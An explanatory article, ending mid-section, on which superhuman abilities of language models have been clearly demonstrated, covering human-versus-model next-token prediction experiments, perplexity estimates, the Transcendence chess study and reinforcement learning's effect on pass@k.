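# Superhuman abilities of language models: what has been clearly demonstrated, and what counts as broad

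## The question and its conditions

Language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers first train them to predict the next token, or piece of text, from everything that comes before it, and in published measurements they do this better than people. The writer eggsyntax asked what else they have been clearly shown to do better than people in a short post, probably from December 2025, on LessWrong, a discussion forum whose members have long been interested in AI. He wrote that next-token prediction was the only superhuman ability of language models he knew of that had been clearly demonstrated. He offered bonus points for another example if at least some people care about the ability for unrelated reasons, and further bonus points if the ability is broad.

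The question came out of an argument about whether a model that learns from human writing can exceed human level. Many people hold that it can't. Others reply that predicting a text is harder than writing one, so the training doesn't limit the model to human level; Yudkowsky (2023) argues this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. eggsyntax thought the reply clearly correct but knew of nobody who had tested it.

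The answer also matters in practice. A hospital that shows its doctors a model's diagnosis has to decide whose judgment stands when the two disagree, and that depends on which of them errs less often. A regulator drafting rules for political advertising would like to know whether a chatbot changes more minds than a skilled canvasser. The people who supervise these systems have a more basic problem, because they check a model's work largely by judging it themselves. That check is much less reliable where the model is better than the best of them, so they need another, such as waiting to see whether a forecast comes true.

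### How developers build a language model

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens. A token is often a whole word and often only part of one: "the" usually makes a single token, while "counterfeiting" might make three. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which runs to tens of thousands of entries or more. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and charges a penalty:

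penalty = −ln(probability that the model gave to the actual next token)

A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the penalty. The developers repeat this over a huge amount of text.

A network with only this training is a base model. It continues whatever text it receives. It finishes a recipe from the opening lines, but it may follow a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

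To turn a model into a chatbot, developers train it further, usually beginning with written examples of good answers. This stage is still next-token prediction, but on much less text, selected more carefully. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and the training algorithm adjusts its weights according to a score. The score may come from people who compare two answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. An answer that nobody has ever written can therefore receive the highest score, whereas in text prediction the right token is always the one in the original text.

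One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thought that the abilities of a pure text predictor were only of theoretical interest by 2024, since developers were by then adding so many other kinds of training. The distinction between text prediction and other training still matters for interpreting the evidence. "Language model" can mean a base model or one that has been trained further, and a success by the second kind does not necessarily show what text prediction alone could achieve.

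It also helps to distinguish the training task from what the trained system can do. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares models with people. In its admittedly simplified account, a child's brain learns addition partly by predicting the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", yet a person doing a sum follows the steps of arithmetic and doesn't feel they are predicting anything. If that is right, researchers can't infer much about what else a model does well from knowing that it learned by prediction, and they have to measure those abilities.

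### Four conditions

eggsyntax's question contains two requirements, that the ability be superhuman and that the demonstration be clear, and the two preferences that carried bonus points. A narrow ability, or one that few people care about, would still answer him in part. An ability that meets all four conditions would answer him in full.

An ability is clearly demonstrated when someone has measured the model and suitable people on the same task, under fair conditions, and found a difference too large and consistent to be due to chance. *Language Models Model Us* (eggsyntax, 2024) reported that gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, could accurately infer demographic information about people from essays they had written. This result was striking but did not meet the standard, because it did not show how well an attentive human reader would have done with the same essays. When eggsyntax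 later asked his question, he said that he knew of no conclusive comparison between models and people on this kind of inference.

An ability is superhuman when the model does better than the best people at the same task. A model might translate Korean contracts better than most people because most people can't read Korean, but this ability is not superhuman if a good professional translator still does the job better.

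An ability is independently valued when people cared about it before language models existed, for reasons unrelated to how developers train them. Next-token prediction does not meet this condition, however large the models' lead. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* reports two experiments in which people did consistently worse than even fairly small models, but nobody had ever paid a person to guess the next token of a web page. A commenter on the forum post *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* doubted that the models are really better at the task, and argued that it is useful only as a stand-in during training, because it leads to skill at reading, writing and mathematics. Oh and Linzen (2026), who study how people read, argue that current models predict upcoming words much better than human readers can, and that this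 has made the models less useful for explaining human reading behaviour.

An ability is broad when the advantage over people holds across many topics, tasks, people and conditions. Superhuman skill at chess would not be broad, because it concerns only one board game. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests whether language models can find the single best move in each of a series of positions, with the chess program Stockfish determining the correct answer. A model that found every one faster than any grandmaster would have a superhuman ability, and an independently valued one, since people have valued skill at chess for centuries. Epoch AI rates the broader significance of chess as low, but gives as one reason for running the test that it plausibly measures spatial reasoning and planning. Only other tests could establish whether a high score would carry over to spatial reasoning or planning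 away from the chessboard.

The broader an ability is, the harder it tends to be to demonstrate clearly. A chess puzzle has one right answer, a computer can grade it immediately, and a tester can give the same thousand puzzles to a model and a grandmaster. Legal advice is a much broader task and is harder to test. Good advisers disagree, the consequences may take years to appear, and a test that covered the whole field would need hundreds of lawyers. The clearest demonstrations are therefore likely to come from narrow tasks, whatever the models' real abilities are.

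### Better than whom?

Writers use the word "superhuman" for several quite different results, and this causes much disagreement about language models. To illustrate the differences, suppose a test consists of 100 passages to translate from Korean, and people score as follows.

| Who takes the test | Passages right |
|---|---|
| Average adult | 1 |
| Average professional translator | 70 |
| Best individual translator | 88 |
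| Team of leading translators with reference works and a week to spend | 97 |

A model that gets 40 passages right is better than the average person, but no client who could afford a professional would want it. At 75 it is better than the average expert. This matters commercially because many clients get a translator of about average skill, though plenty of working translators would still do better. At 90 it is better than the best individual, and this is the first of these scores where "superhuman" applies without qualification. At 99 it is better than what people can achieve together with time and tools.

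The average person is a weak standard for any skill that takes years to learn. In this example, a pocket dictionary would beat it. Comparison with the average expert is often the most useful in practice, because someone deciding whether to consult a model usually has an ordinary expert as the alternative. But it doesn't answer eggsyntax's question. That dispute is about whether human level itself is a limit, and a model that beats the average doctor or programmer but loses to the good ones is still within the human range.

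The best individual is also hard to find. If a researcher recruits 50 translators, the best translator in the world is unlikely to be among them. Strictly, a win over all 50 shows only that the model is better than those 50. How far the result generalizes to other translators depends on how the researcher chose the participants and how large the margin was.

It matters how models compare with teams that have tools, because people do much of their serious work that way. Hospitals hold case conferences, and laboratories have libraries and computers. A model can beat every member of such a group working alone and from memory and still add nothing to what the group normally achieves. Teams' tools now include language models, which they did not a few years ago, so a tester who compares a model with "people and their tools" has to specify which tools. Otherwise, the comparison may be between one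 language model and a person using another.

### Two easy answers

Recall of facts is an obvious candidate, since no person can answer questions from memory on as many subjects as a current language model. The post's discussion set recall aside because databases were already superhuman in the same way by the early 1970s. That is true, but it does not show which condition recall fails. Read literally, the conditions come close to including recall, because people have always valued knowledge and the models' advantage over any unaided individual covers nearly every topic.

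The dispute is over whether a system that learns from human writing can go beyond the writers. Recalling more facts than any one person does not settle this, because each fact a model correctly recalls from its training text was known to someone who wrote it down. If a person can use a library or a search engine, the model's advantage is mostly speed. A model does something different when it combines facts that no single person holds together, such as a symptom familiar to one kind of specialist and a drug reaction familiar to another. The ability is then diagnosis, and the test is a comparison with diagnosticians.

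The other easy answer, suggested in the same discussion, is continuing base64 text. Base64 writes any computer data as plain text, using one of 64 letters, digits and symbols for each group of six bits. The example was "Rm91ciBzY29yZSBhbmQgc", which encodes the opening of Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address as far as "Four score and", plus the first six bits of the "s" in "seven". A base model would probably continue such a string much more accurately than any person. An unaided person would have to recognise the scheme, decode the characters, remember the speech, and encode the rest of "seven" as "2V2ZW4g", regrouping the bits across the boundaries between letters.

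Nobody needs to do this by hand, because a few lines of software convert text to base64 and back without error. A person with that software and a copy of the speech would produce a perfect continuation. The suggestion was also a prediction about the result of a comparison, and no measurement supported it. The task also barely differs from the training task, because a model that continues encoded text is still predicting the next token, only in an unfamiliar encoding.

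## Next-token prediction, measured on people and models

Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger, Lawrence Chan and Euan McLean used two online games to compare people with language models at next-token prediction, the task the models train on. They posted their first results in 2022 and published a revised, peer-reviewed version, *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, in 2024. The games used passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, rather than text written for a test.

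### Guessing one token at a time

In the first game, a player reads the start of a passage and guesses the next token. The website then reveals the correct token, and the player guesses the one after it, continuing through the passage. The score is top-1 accuracy, the share of tokens the player or model guesses correctly. A model's guess is the token it gives the highest probability.

Sixty people played for $30 an hour. Some were staff or advisers of the researchers' laboratory, and the rest were members of a Facebook group. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. The 38 players who gave at least 50 answers got 30% right. GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2020, scored 56% on the same dataset. Even GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with 125 million weights, scored higher than every player.

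Practice made little difference. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. But that is a small group, and five hours is little practice for any skill.

Some of the test passages may have been in the models' training data, a problem called contamination that would have given the models an unfair advantage. The GPT-Neo models trained on the Pile, a large text collection that may overlap with OpenWebText. To check whether this mattered, the researchers compared the models' accuracy on Pile passages from the training set and on passages held back from it. GPT-Neo-125M got 48.1% on the training passages and 48.3% on the held-back ones, and two larger models showed equally small differences. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

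The use of tokens is a more serious problem, because people think in words. A player who correctly predicts "counterfeiting" still has to know where the software splits it into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues rescored the game using only tokens that were whole words, which made up 62% of the total, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. This may be because players had struggled with word fragments. But the filter also removed many rare names, and models have learned far more of those than any player has, so some of what it removed was a real advantage for the models. The study cannot separate the two effects.

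### Perplexity

Top-1 accuracy ignores everything except the first choice. A predictor whose second choice is right gets no more credit than one that had ruled the right token out. Models train to spread probability well over all the tokens, and the usual measure of that is perplexity. It uses the same penalty as their training:

perplexity = e^(average penalty)

Perplexity measures how uncertain a predictor is about the next token, so lower is better. If a predictor gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 at three successive places, its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. On held-out passages from the Pile, GPT-Neo-125M had a perplexity of about 29, and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had one of about 12.

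Perplexity heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A predictor that always gives the right token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. If that probability drops to one in a million for one token in ten, the perplexity rises above 7.

The calculation is easy for a model, because it outputs a probability for every token. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities at each place in a text. Psychologists have long used the cloze task instead, in which many people complete the same sentence and the researcher counts how often each word appears. This works for common answers, but Oh and Linzen point out that measuring the difference between two unlikely words would take answers from many millions of people. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) presents evidence that this low resolution is one reason cloze data explain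 reading effort less well than model probabilities do.

### Recovering a probability from comparisons

The second game asks people for something easier, namely how likely one token is compared with another. Write h(x|c) for the probability that a person gives to token x after the context c, and y for the token that actually came next. The ratio between the two is

r(x,y|c) = h(x|c) / h(y|c)

A person's probabilities for all tokens add up to 1. Adding up the ratios for every token x in the vocabulary therefore gives 1 / h(y|c), and turning that over gives the number the researchers need:

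h(y|c) = 1 / (sum over x of r(x,y|c))

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "mat", "sofa" and "roof", and the true next token after "The cat sat on the" is "mat". A player who thinks "sofa" and "mat" are equally likely answers 50% when comparing them. A player who answers 20% for "roof" against "mat" thinks "roof" is a quarter as likely as "mat".

| Token | Player's answer for it against "mat" | Ratio to "mat" | Probability recovered |
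|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (same token) | 1 | 0.44 |
| sofa | 50% | 1 | 0.44 |
| roof | 20% | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The ratios add up to 2.25, so the player's probability for "mat" is 1 / 2.25, or about 0.44. Asking the player for that probability directly would have given away the answer.

With a real vocabulary this would still take about 50,000 questions for each token. Most of the sum comes from a few likely tokens, however, so the researchers used importance sampling: they drew the tokens to ask about from a model that favours likely ones, and then corrected for the favouritism. The model was GPT-2 small, with 117 million weights. If g(x|c) is the probability it gives to x, the correction is to divide each ratio by g(x|c) and take the average over the n tokens drawn:

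h(y|c) ≈ 1 / (average of r(x,y|c) / g(x|c))

If GPT-2 small gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, "sofa" 0.4 and "roof" 0.1, the corrected ratios are 1 / 0.5 = 2 for "mat", 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 for "sofa" and 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5 for "roof". All three are close to the true sum of 2.25, so a few draws give a good estimate. The estimate needs fewer draws when the model's probabilities are closer to the person's.

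The sampling creates a new problem, because players know that a language model supplied the wrong candidate, and a clever player can use this to adjust their answer. In a choice between "mat" and "roof", the player above finds "mat" four times as likely and should answer 80%. But GPT-2 small proposes "mat" five times as often as "roof", so "mat" is also more likely to be the wrong candidate. A player who accounted for both facts would answer 44%, and the researchers could no longer read the four-to-one ratio from the answer.

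They solved this with a weighted reward. Call the two candidates a and b, and let p be the player's stated probability that a is the true one. The player receives

g(a|c) × ln(p) if a is the true token

g(b|c) × ln(1 − p) if b is the true token

From the player's point of view, the chance that a is true and b is the decoy is proportional to h(a|c) × g(b|c), and the chance of the reverse is proportional to h(b|c) × g(a|c). Multiplying each chance by its reward puts the same factor in front of both parts:

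expected reward = constant × g(a|c) × g(b|c) × [h(a|c) × ln(p) + h(b|c) × ln(1 − p)]

The factor in front has no effect on which p is best. The bracket is largest when p = h(a|c) / (h(a|c) + h(b|c)), which is 80% for "mat" against "roof". The player scores highest by honestly comparing the two words and gains nothing from thinking about GPT-2. The website's instructions simplify this to playing as if the decoy were a random token from the whole vocabulary.

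### The result of the second game and its weak points

Of the 54 participants, 19 completed a set of 40 questions and 11 completed a set of 80, for a total of 1,640 comparisons. Each context was at most 120 tokens long, and participants chose among eleven answers from 1% to 99%. The researchers tested language models the same way, including versions whose answers they rounded to the same eleven values. People's estimated perplexity was higher than that of the GPT-2 models, including GPT-2 small.

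Several features of the game put the players at a disadvantage. Some found the scoring hard to understand. Many people are also badly calibrated (things they call 90% likely don't happen 90% of the time), and perplexity is very sensitive to this. The players could choose from only eleven answers, which made their estimates less precise. When the researchers rounded all the answers more coarsely, the models' perplexity rose a lot and the players' hardly changed, which suggests that the players' finer distinctions had contained little information. Part of the measured gap therefore comes from people's difficulty in stating probabilities, and a person may know more about a text than their answers show. Critics also dispute whether the comparison was fair, since a model receives its tokens directly and a person has to read a screen and operate a website.

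The estimation method also has an error in the opposite direction. Suppose GPT-2 small had given "roof" a probability of only 0.001. The corrected ratio for "roof" would then be 250, but "roof" would be drawn only once in a thousand draws. With about ten draws per context, the researchers would nearly always miss it, put the sum at about 2 and estimate the player's probability for "mat" as 0.5 instead of the true 0.44. This error makes predictors look better than they are, especially those unlike GPT-2 small. In a test on models whose true loss was known, with about 40 draws per context, the method underestimated the loss by at most 0.5 bits, enough to make perplexity look about 30% lower than it is. Shlegeris and colleagues judged this acceptable because the differences they found between people and models were much larger.

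The 1,640 answers covered only 120 pairs of a context and its true next token, a small sample given how much the penalty varies from one token to another. The method also assumes that all players share the same probabilities, which can't be quite right. Still, people did worse than the models when the researchers repeatedly left out a random half of the players, and also when they kept only the 84 contexts where the right answer was a whole word. The researchers concluded that human perplexity is high but that they had no good way to measure it precisely. The first game is stronger evidence because its players didn't have to state probabilities.

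### Where the figure of 12 came from

Before these experiments, in a 2020 presentation on GPT-3, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave people a perplexity of about 12 and GPT-3 one of 20.5, which would make people far better predictors. Contributors to a LessWrong discussion, *Where is human level on text prediction? (GPTs task)*, noticed that the two figures came from different collections of text. They disagreed about what a fair comparison would show. One thought GPT-3 was still well short of human performance, and another thought it was probably already far beyond it.

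A bigger problem than the mismatch of texts is that the human perplexity estimate of 12 comes from a study in which no people predicted words, *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance* (Shen, Oualil and colleagues, 2017). The researchers gave two dozen early language models the first eight words of 400 newspaper sentences and had them complete each sentence by always choosing the most probable next word. Then 288 people on a crowdsourcing site rated how human the sentences looked. A model's score was the number of its sentences that raters found clearly human divided by the number they found clearly not human. The best model had a perplexity of 33.6 and a score of 3.51, while the original sentences scored 7.95.

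The researchers fitted a cubic curve to the models' results and extended it until it reached 7.95, at a perplexity of 12. This estimates how well a model would have to predict before its sentences passed for human ones, and it depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the last data point. The individual results were also quite noisy, since a model with a perplexity of 35.9 scored only 1.54 and a slightly worse predictor, at 37.5, scored 2.60.

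Shen and colleagues found support in the work of the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had people guess English text letter by letter around 1950. His lower bound of about 0.65 bits per letter converts to a perplexity of 11.8 per word, but the true figure could be as high as roughly 140, which corresponds to his upper bound of about 1.3 bits per letter. OpenAI once gave an even lower human perplexity, between 1 and 2, for a test called LAMBADA. It cited no source, and the test only involves predicting single words that readers can work out from a long passage.

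### Crowds and newer models

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) compared people with GPT-2 directly in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, as part of a study of whether the brain predicts words as it listens. People went through the transcript of a 30-minute podcast and typed a guess for every next word, with fifty people guessing each one. The average person was right 28% of the time and GPT-2 was right 36% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the".

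This study measured prediction of whole words, which avoids the problem with tokens, and the average human score was close to that in the token game. The conditions favoured GPT-2, which could use up to 1,024 tokens of context, while people saw at most ten words at a time. However, people who began partway through the story had already listened to it up to that point.

In their figures, GPT-2 and the people were both right on 27.6% of the words, only GPT-2 was right on 8.4%, and only the people were right on 9.2%. The human figures appear to be for the fifty people's most common guess. If so, that guess was right 36.8% of the time, about level with GPT-2's 36.0%, although GPT-2 was clearly better than the average person. People make different mistakes, so their most common guess is right much more often than a typical individual's.

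GPT-2 is now very old, and researchers have mostly compared newer models with people through reading speed, a less direct test than repeating the guessing game. People read predictable words faster, so if a word is much more predictable to a model than to readers, reading times estimated from the model will be too short. Oh and Linzen report that this mismatch has grown as models have improved, and they attribute it to two kinds of memory.

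The first is memory of the training data. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, whereas Meta's Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model is likely to predict "Tupelo", while many readers never knew or have forgotten where he was born. The second is memory of the text at hand. A model can look back at the exact wording of a name that appeared thousands of words earlier. When a text repeats a passage, models predict the repeated words with near certainty, but people don't. Oh and Linzen describe the evidence for this explanation as preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary reading studies that didn't vary the demands on memory.

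Models do not have the same advantage at predicting what other people would say. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used 3,085 unfinished sentences, each with at least 100 human answers. For example, the most common answer to "He hated bees and feared encountering a" was "hive". They compared the answers with the probabilities from Pythia, a family of open base models, in sizes up to 2.8 billion weights. Larger models matched people better, but even the best gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three quarters of the people had chosen. This is consistent with the other results, because the models were trained to predict the next token of documents, and a web page often continues with something other than the first word that comes to mind.

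None of these studies tested expert predictors, because nobody has spent years training to guess tokens the way chess players train at chess. Shlegeris and colleagues allow that some people might beat GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but they think it very unlikely that even the best could beat substantially larger models. They are probably right, because the most practised players reached at most 32% and GPT-3 reached 56%, a gap that seems too large for tokenization to explain or a few more weeks of practice to close. Next-token prediction is therefore a clearly demonstrated superhuman ability for models of GPT-3's size and above. For the smallest models in the study, the safer claim is that they do better than the average person.

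### Predicting well and writing badly

GPT-2 could beat most adults at predicting text, even though it wrote much worse than they did, in paragraphs that drifted off the subject and contradicted themselves. This is possible because a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor has to spread its probability over all the ways a stranger might have continued. Predictions therefore improve with knowledge that doesn't make a paragraph more coherent, such as whether a site writes "colour" or "color", how often a caption ends with the photographer's name, and which surnames are common in Ohio.

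Perplexity strengthens the effect because it averages over tokens. In a passage of 100 tokens, for example, 98 might be routine and two might determine whether the passage makes sense. The invented figures below show the probability each predictor gives to the right token.

| Predictor | At 98 routine tokens | At 2 decisive tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.2 |
| Person | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.3 |

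The model scores much better on perplexity. But if it writes the passage itself, it will probably go wrong at both decisive places, and each mistake then becomes part of the context for everything after it. One contributor to the forum discussion of GPT-3, *Where is human level on text prediction? (GPTs task)*, suspected something similar, that models gain most of their lead from frequent small patterns that people ignore because these have little to do with what people care about.

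Someone else in that discussion had worried that predicting internet text as well as a person might require human-level general intelligence. He added that if GPT-3 already predicted better than people, this hypothesis was more or less dead. In the experiments, GPT-3 beat the players, and so did a model with a small fraction of its weights. A model can evidently surpass people in average prediction long before it reasons or writes at a human level. Whether better prediction eventually requires those abilities, and whether human text limits them, are separate questions.

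The result still fails the condition of independent value. Engineers wanted good text prediction before chatbots existed, but they wanted it as a component of other systems. Speech-recognition software, for example, used it to choose between word sequences that fitted the same sounds, and customers were paying for accurate transcripts.

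## Whether training on human text limits a model to human level

The argument for a ceiling is that a model trained on human text can at best equal the people who wrote it, however well it predicts their next token. It could predict the text by working out what those people would write next, so training would never reward knowledge or ability beyond theirs. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a LessWrong post that argues against this view, illustrates it with two examples. Nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so no web page contains it and predicting text doesn't require it. The web also contains no proofs that are too hard for every living mathematician.

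### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The post replies that text records much more than its writers' abilities. Suppose somebody puts online thousands of games that the chess program Stockfish played against itself. To predict the moves really well, a model would have to play chess about as well as Stockfish, which is far better than any person. Commenters gave the results sections of scientific papers as another example, since researchers wouldn't have needed the experiments if they could predict the results.

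*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* makes a related argument about text that people do make up themselves. A writer can pick two prime numbers, multiply them, and write the product followed by the primes, as in "8051, 83, 97". A predictor that has read only as far as 8051 has to find its factors, which is much harder than multiplying when the numbers are long. A writer may also spend days on a paragraph, while the model does a limited amount of computation for each token. Yudkowsky uses the factoring example to show that a predictor may need more ability than the writer had, though he doesn't expect models to factorize large numbers.

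Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a different reply in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that predicting people well means learning how their thoughts, feelings and characteristics lead to what they do. A user could then ask the model what a very insightful and capable person would do. Such a person may not exist, but a good enough predictor could extrapolate from real people.

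These arguments show that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, but they don't show that any actual network gets that far, and *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* explicitly doesn't claim this. Yudkowsky went further and called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. One reviewer accepted only the weaker claim that being a human is not enough to solve the task, but that is sufficient to refute the argument for a ceiling at human level.

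A model can also have abilities that its output doesn't show. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to foresee his mistakes. When she plays him, she makes those mistakes even though she could do better. Similarly, if a model continues a weak player's chess game as that player would, it plays weak chess even if it could find better moves.

These arguments don't rule out a weaker claim, that progress would slow down around human level without stopping there. Human text is an unusually rich source because its writers have already observed the world and condensed what they found. To go beyond them, a model would need new observations, and running experiments and waiting for results is much slower and more expensive than reading. This reasoning is convincing for facts such as the genome of a virus that nobody has sequenced, but less so for skills like chess,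 where a computer can generate and score new games at almost no cost.

### The ceiling as a theorem

Researchers at Harvard and elsewhere tested the argument directly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that word for a model that performs better than the best of the people who produced its training data. Their mathematical setting is idealized. Several players write the data, each of them is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, and the model learns the data perfectly. For every position,

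model's probability for a move = average of the players' probabilities for that move

If the model picks its moves at random according to these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the players' expected scores. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so at least one player does at least as well as the model, and the ceiling argument is correct under these assumptions.

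The way out is to pick the moves differently. Developers control how a model chooses among its options with a setting called temperature, T, which reshapes the probabilities:

new probability is proportional to (old probability)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. Lower temperatures favour the options that were already likely. If three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and at 0.1 the leading move gets 0.998. Close to zero, the model always plays its most probable move. (The proofs in *Transcendence* use a slightly different formula that has the same limit.)

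The most probable move is the one the most players favor, so a model at low temperature in effect takes a vote. Suppose each position has two possible moves, and three players each independently choose the right one 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, although no player does better than 70%. A model that has learned from all three players is right 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 78.4% of the time near zero. With eleven such players, the model would be right 92% of the time near zero.

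Zhang and colleagues prove that a model outperforms the best player at low temperatures exactly when always choosing the most probable move would. Whether it would depends on the players' mistakes. If the three players always go wrong in the same positions, their majority is right 70% of the time and voting doesn't help. If their mistakes are independent but each player is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, so voting hurts. The data must be diverse, meaning that people make different mistakes, and the right answer must still be the most common.

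### Chess players who learned from weaker ones

Zhang and colleagues trained small networks of 50 million weights on games from Lichess, a free chess website that published about a billion games between January and October 2023. They chose games by players whose ratings were below a limit. The networks saw only the written record of each game, one character at a time, and learned to predict how it continued. They never received the rules, a picture of the board or any reward for winning.

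Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The ratings below are for a temperature of 0.001.

| Highest player rating in the training games | Network's rating in play |
|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1450 to 1500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 |
| 1500 | no clear gain over 1500 |

By the usual rating formula, a player with a 450-point advantage should score about 93% of the points. The network trained only on games by players rated 1000 or below was therefore much stronger than everyone it had learned from. The comparison is indirect, because the networks never played those people. The researchers derived the networks' ratings from Stockfish's, which they had estimated in matches against bots that imitate human players. An error in that estimate might account for part of the 200-point gain in the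 second row, but could hardly account for a gain of 450 points.

A comparison of individual moves fits the voting explanation. In 100 games played by the lowest-rated network, the researchers compared the moves it made at a temperature of 0.001 with those it would have made at 1. The low temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. Its moves matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one bad blunder, and if different players blunder in different ways, a vote removes most blunders.

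To explain why the third network failed, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated one who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in this way. Better players may share the same gaps in their understanding, which voting cannot repair. The researchers measured how much players' choices varied in about 3,000 common positions for each rating limit and found less variety as the limit rose. This supports the explanation only weakly, because varied choices are not quite the same as independent mistakes. There were also only three datasets, the common positions came mostly from openings and endgames, and nobody varied the diversity while holding the players' strength constant.

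In the podcast study by Goldstein and colleagues, the most common guess of fifty people was likewise right much more often than a typical person's. The vote beats each player, but a group of players choosing moves by majority might have done as well as the network, which suggests a limit to this way of surpassing humans. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

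### Combining what different people know

Their theorem assumes that every author is equally likely to have written about any topic. Real authors mostly write about what they know, which helps a model even without a low temperature. For example, suppose a doctor and a lawyer answer four-option questions, half medical and half legal. Each is always right in their own field and guesses at random in the other, so each scores 62.5%. If they write equally often about both fields, a model that imitates the mixture also scores 62.5% at a temperature of 1. If the doctor writes 90% of the medical text and the lawyer writes 90% of the legal text, the model scores 92.5%.

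In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection. They tested it with a large network of facts about fictional people and places, which no model could have seen before. They divided the network into 5,000 areas and created simulated experts who each knew only a small part of it, then trained a GPT-2 model on paragraphs written by these experts. With enough experts, the model answered nearly every question correctly even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided that they wrote mostly about their own areas. It did so even though the experts could share misconceptions about subjects they didn't know, which would make a simple vote among them fail.

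This is still only recall of facts that somebody wrote down. A more interesting case is a question that no single author could answer. For example, one expert knows where a singer was born, another knows who founded that town, and the question is who founded the singer's birthplace.

Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model, with one billion weights, on the separate facts and on up to 80,000 examples linking two facts that the same expert knew. It learned the separate facts almost perfectly, but it correctly answered only 34% of questions that linked facts from two different experts. Simple shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent answer of the right type, scored 20%. Rewording the training paragraphs in more varied ways raised the model's accuracy to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step first, a technique called chain of thought, raised it to over 60%.

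The model could therefore answer some questions that none of its sources could, but it failed on many others even though it had learned both facts. Chain of thought probably helped so much because, once the model has written down the town, it only has to recall a second fact that somebody knew. Combining a symptom with a drug reaction in a real patient is much harder than recalling two linked facts in turn. As Abreu and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment also doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

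### Reinforcement learning

Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, stated that human performance on a task is not an upper bound for a language model. His reasons were that models learn from far more text than anyone could read, and that reinforcement learning doesn't need people to demonstrate good answers. He compared reinforcement learning for language models with the methods that produced superhuman Go programs. He also cited the early token-guessing results and a study in which people taught models to do some simple tasks more accurately than the people did.

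When human judges provide the reward, their judgment limits how far training can go. This limit can still be above their own performance, since many people who couldn't write a good summary can recognise one. Automatic checks, such as comparing a maths answer with the known one, need no human judges.

A common method has the model write several solutions to each problem. A correct solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

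advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so the training makes solutions like the correct ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The training can only reinforce successes the model already has occasionally, which raises the suspicion that it adds no new abilities.

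Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The invented example below has two problems, A and B.

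| | Chance on A | Chance on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

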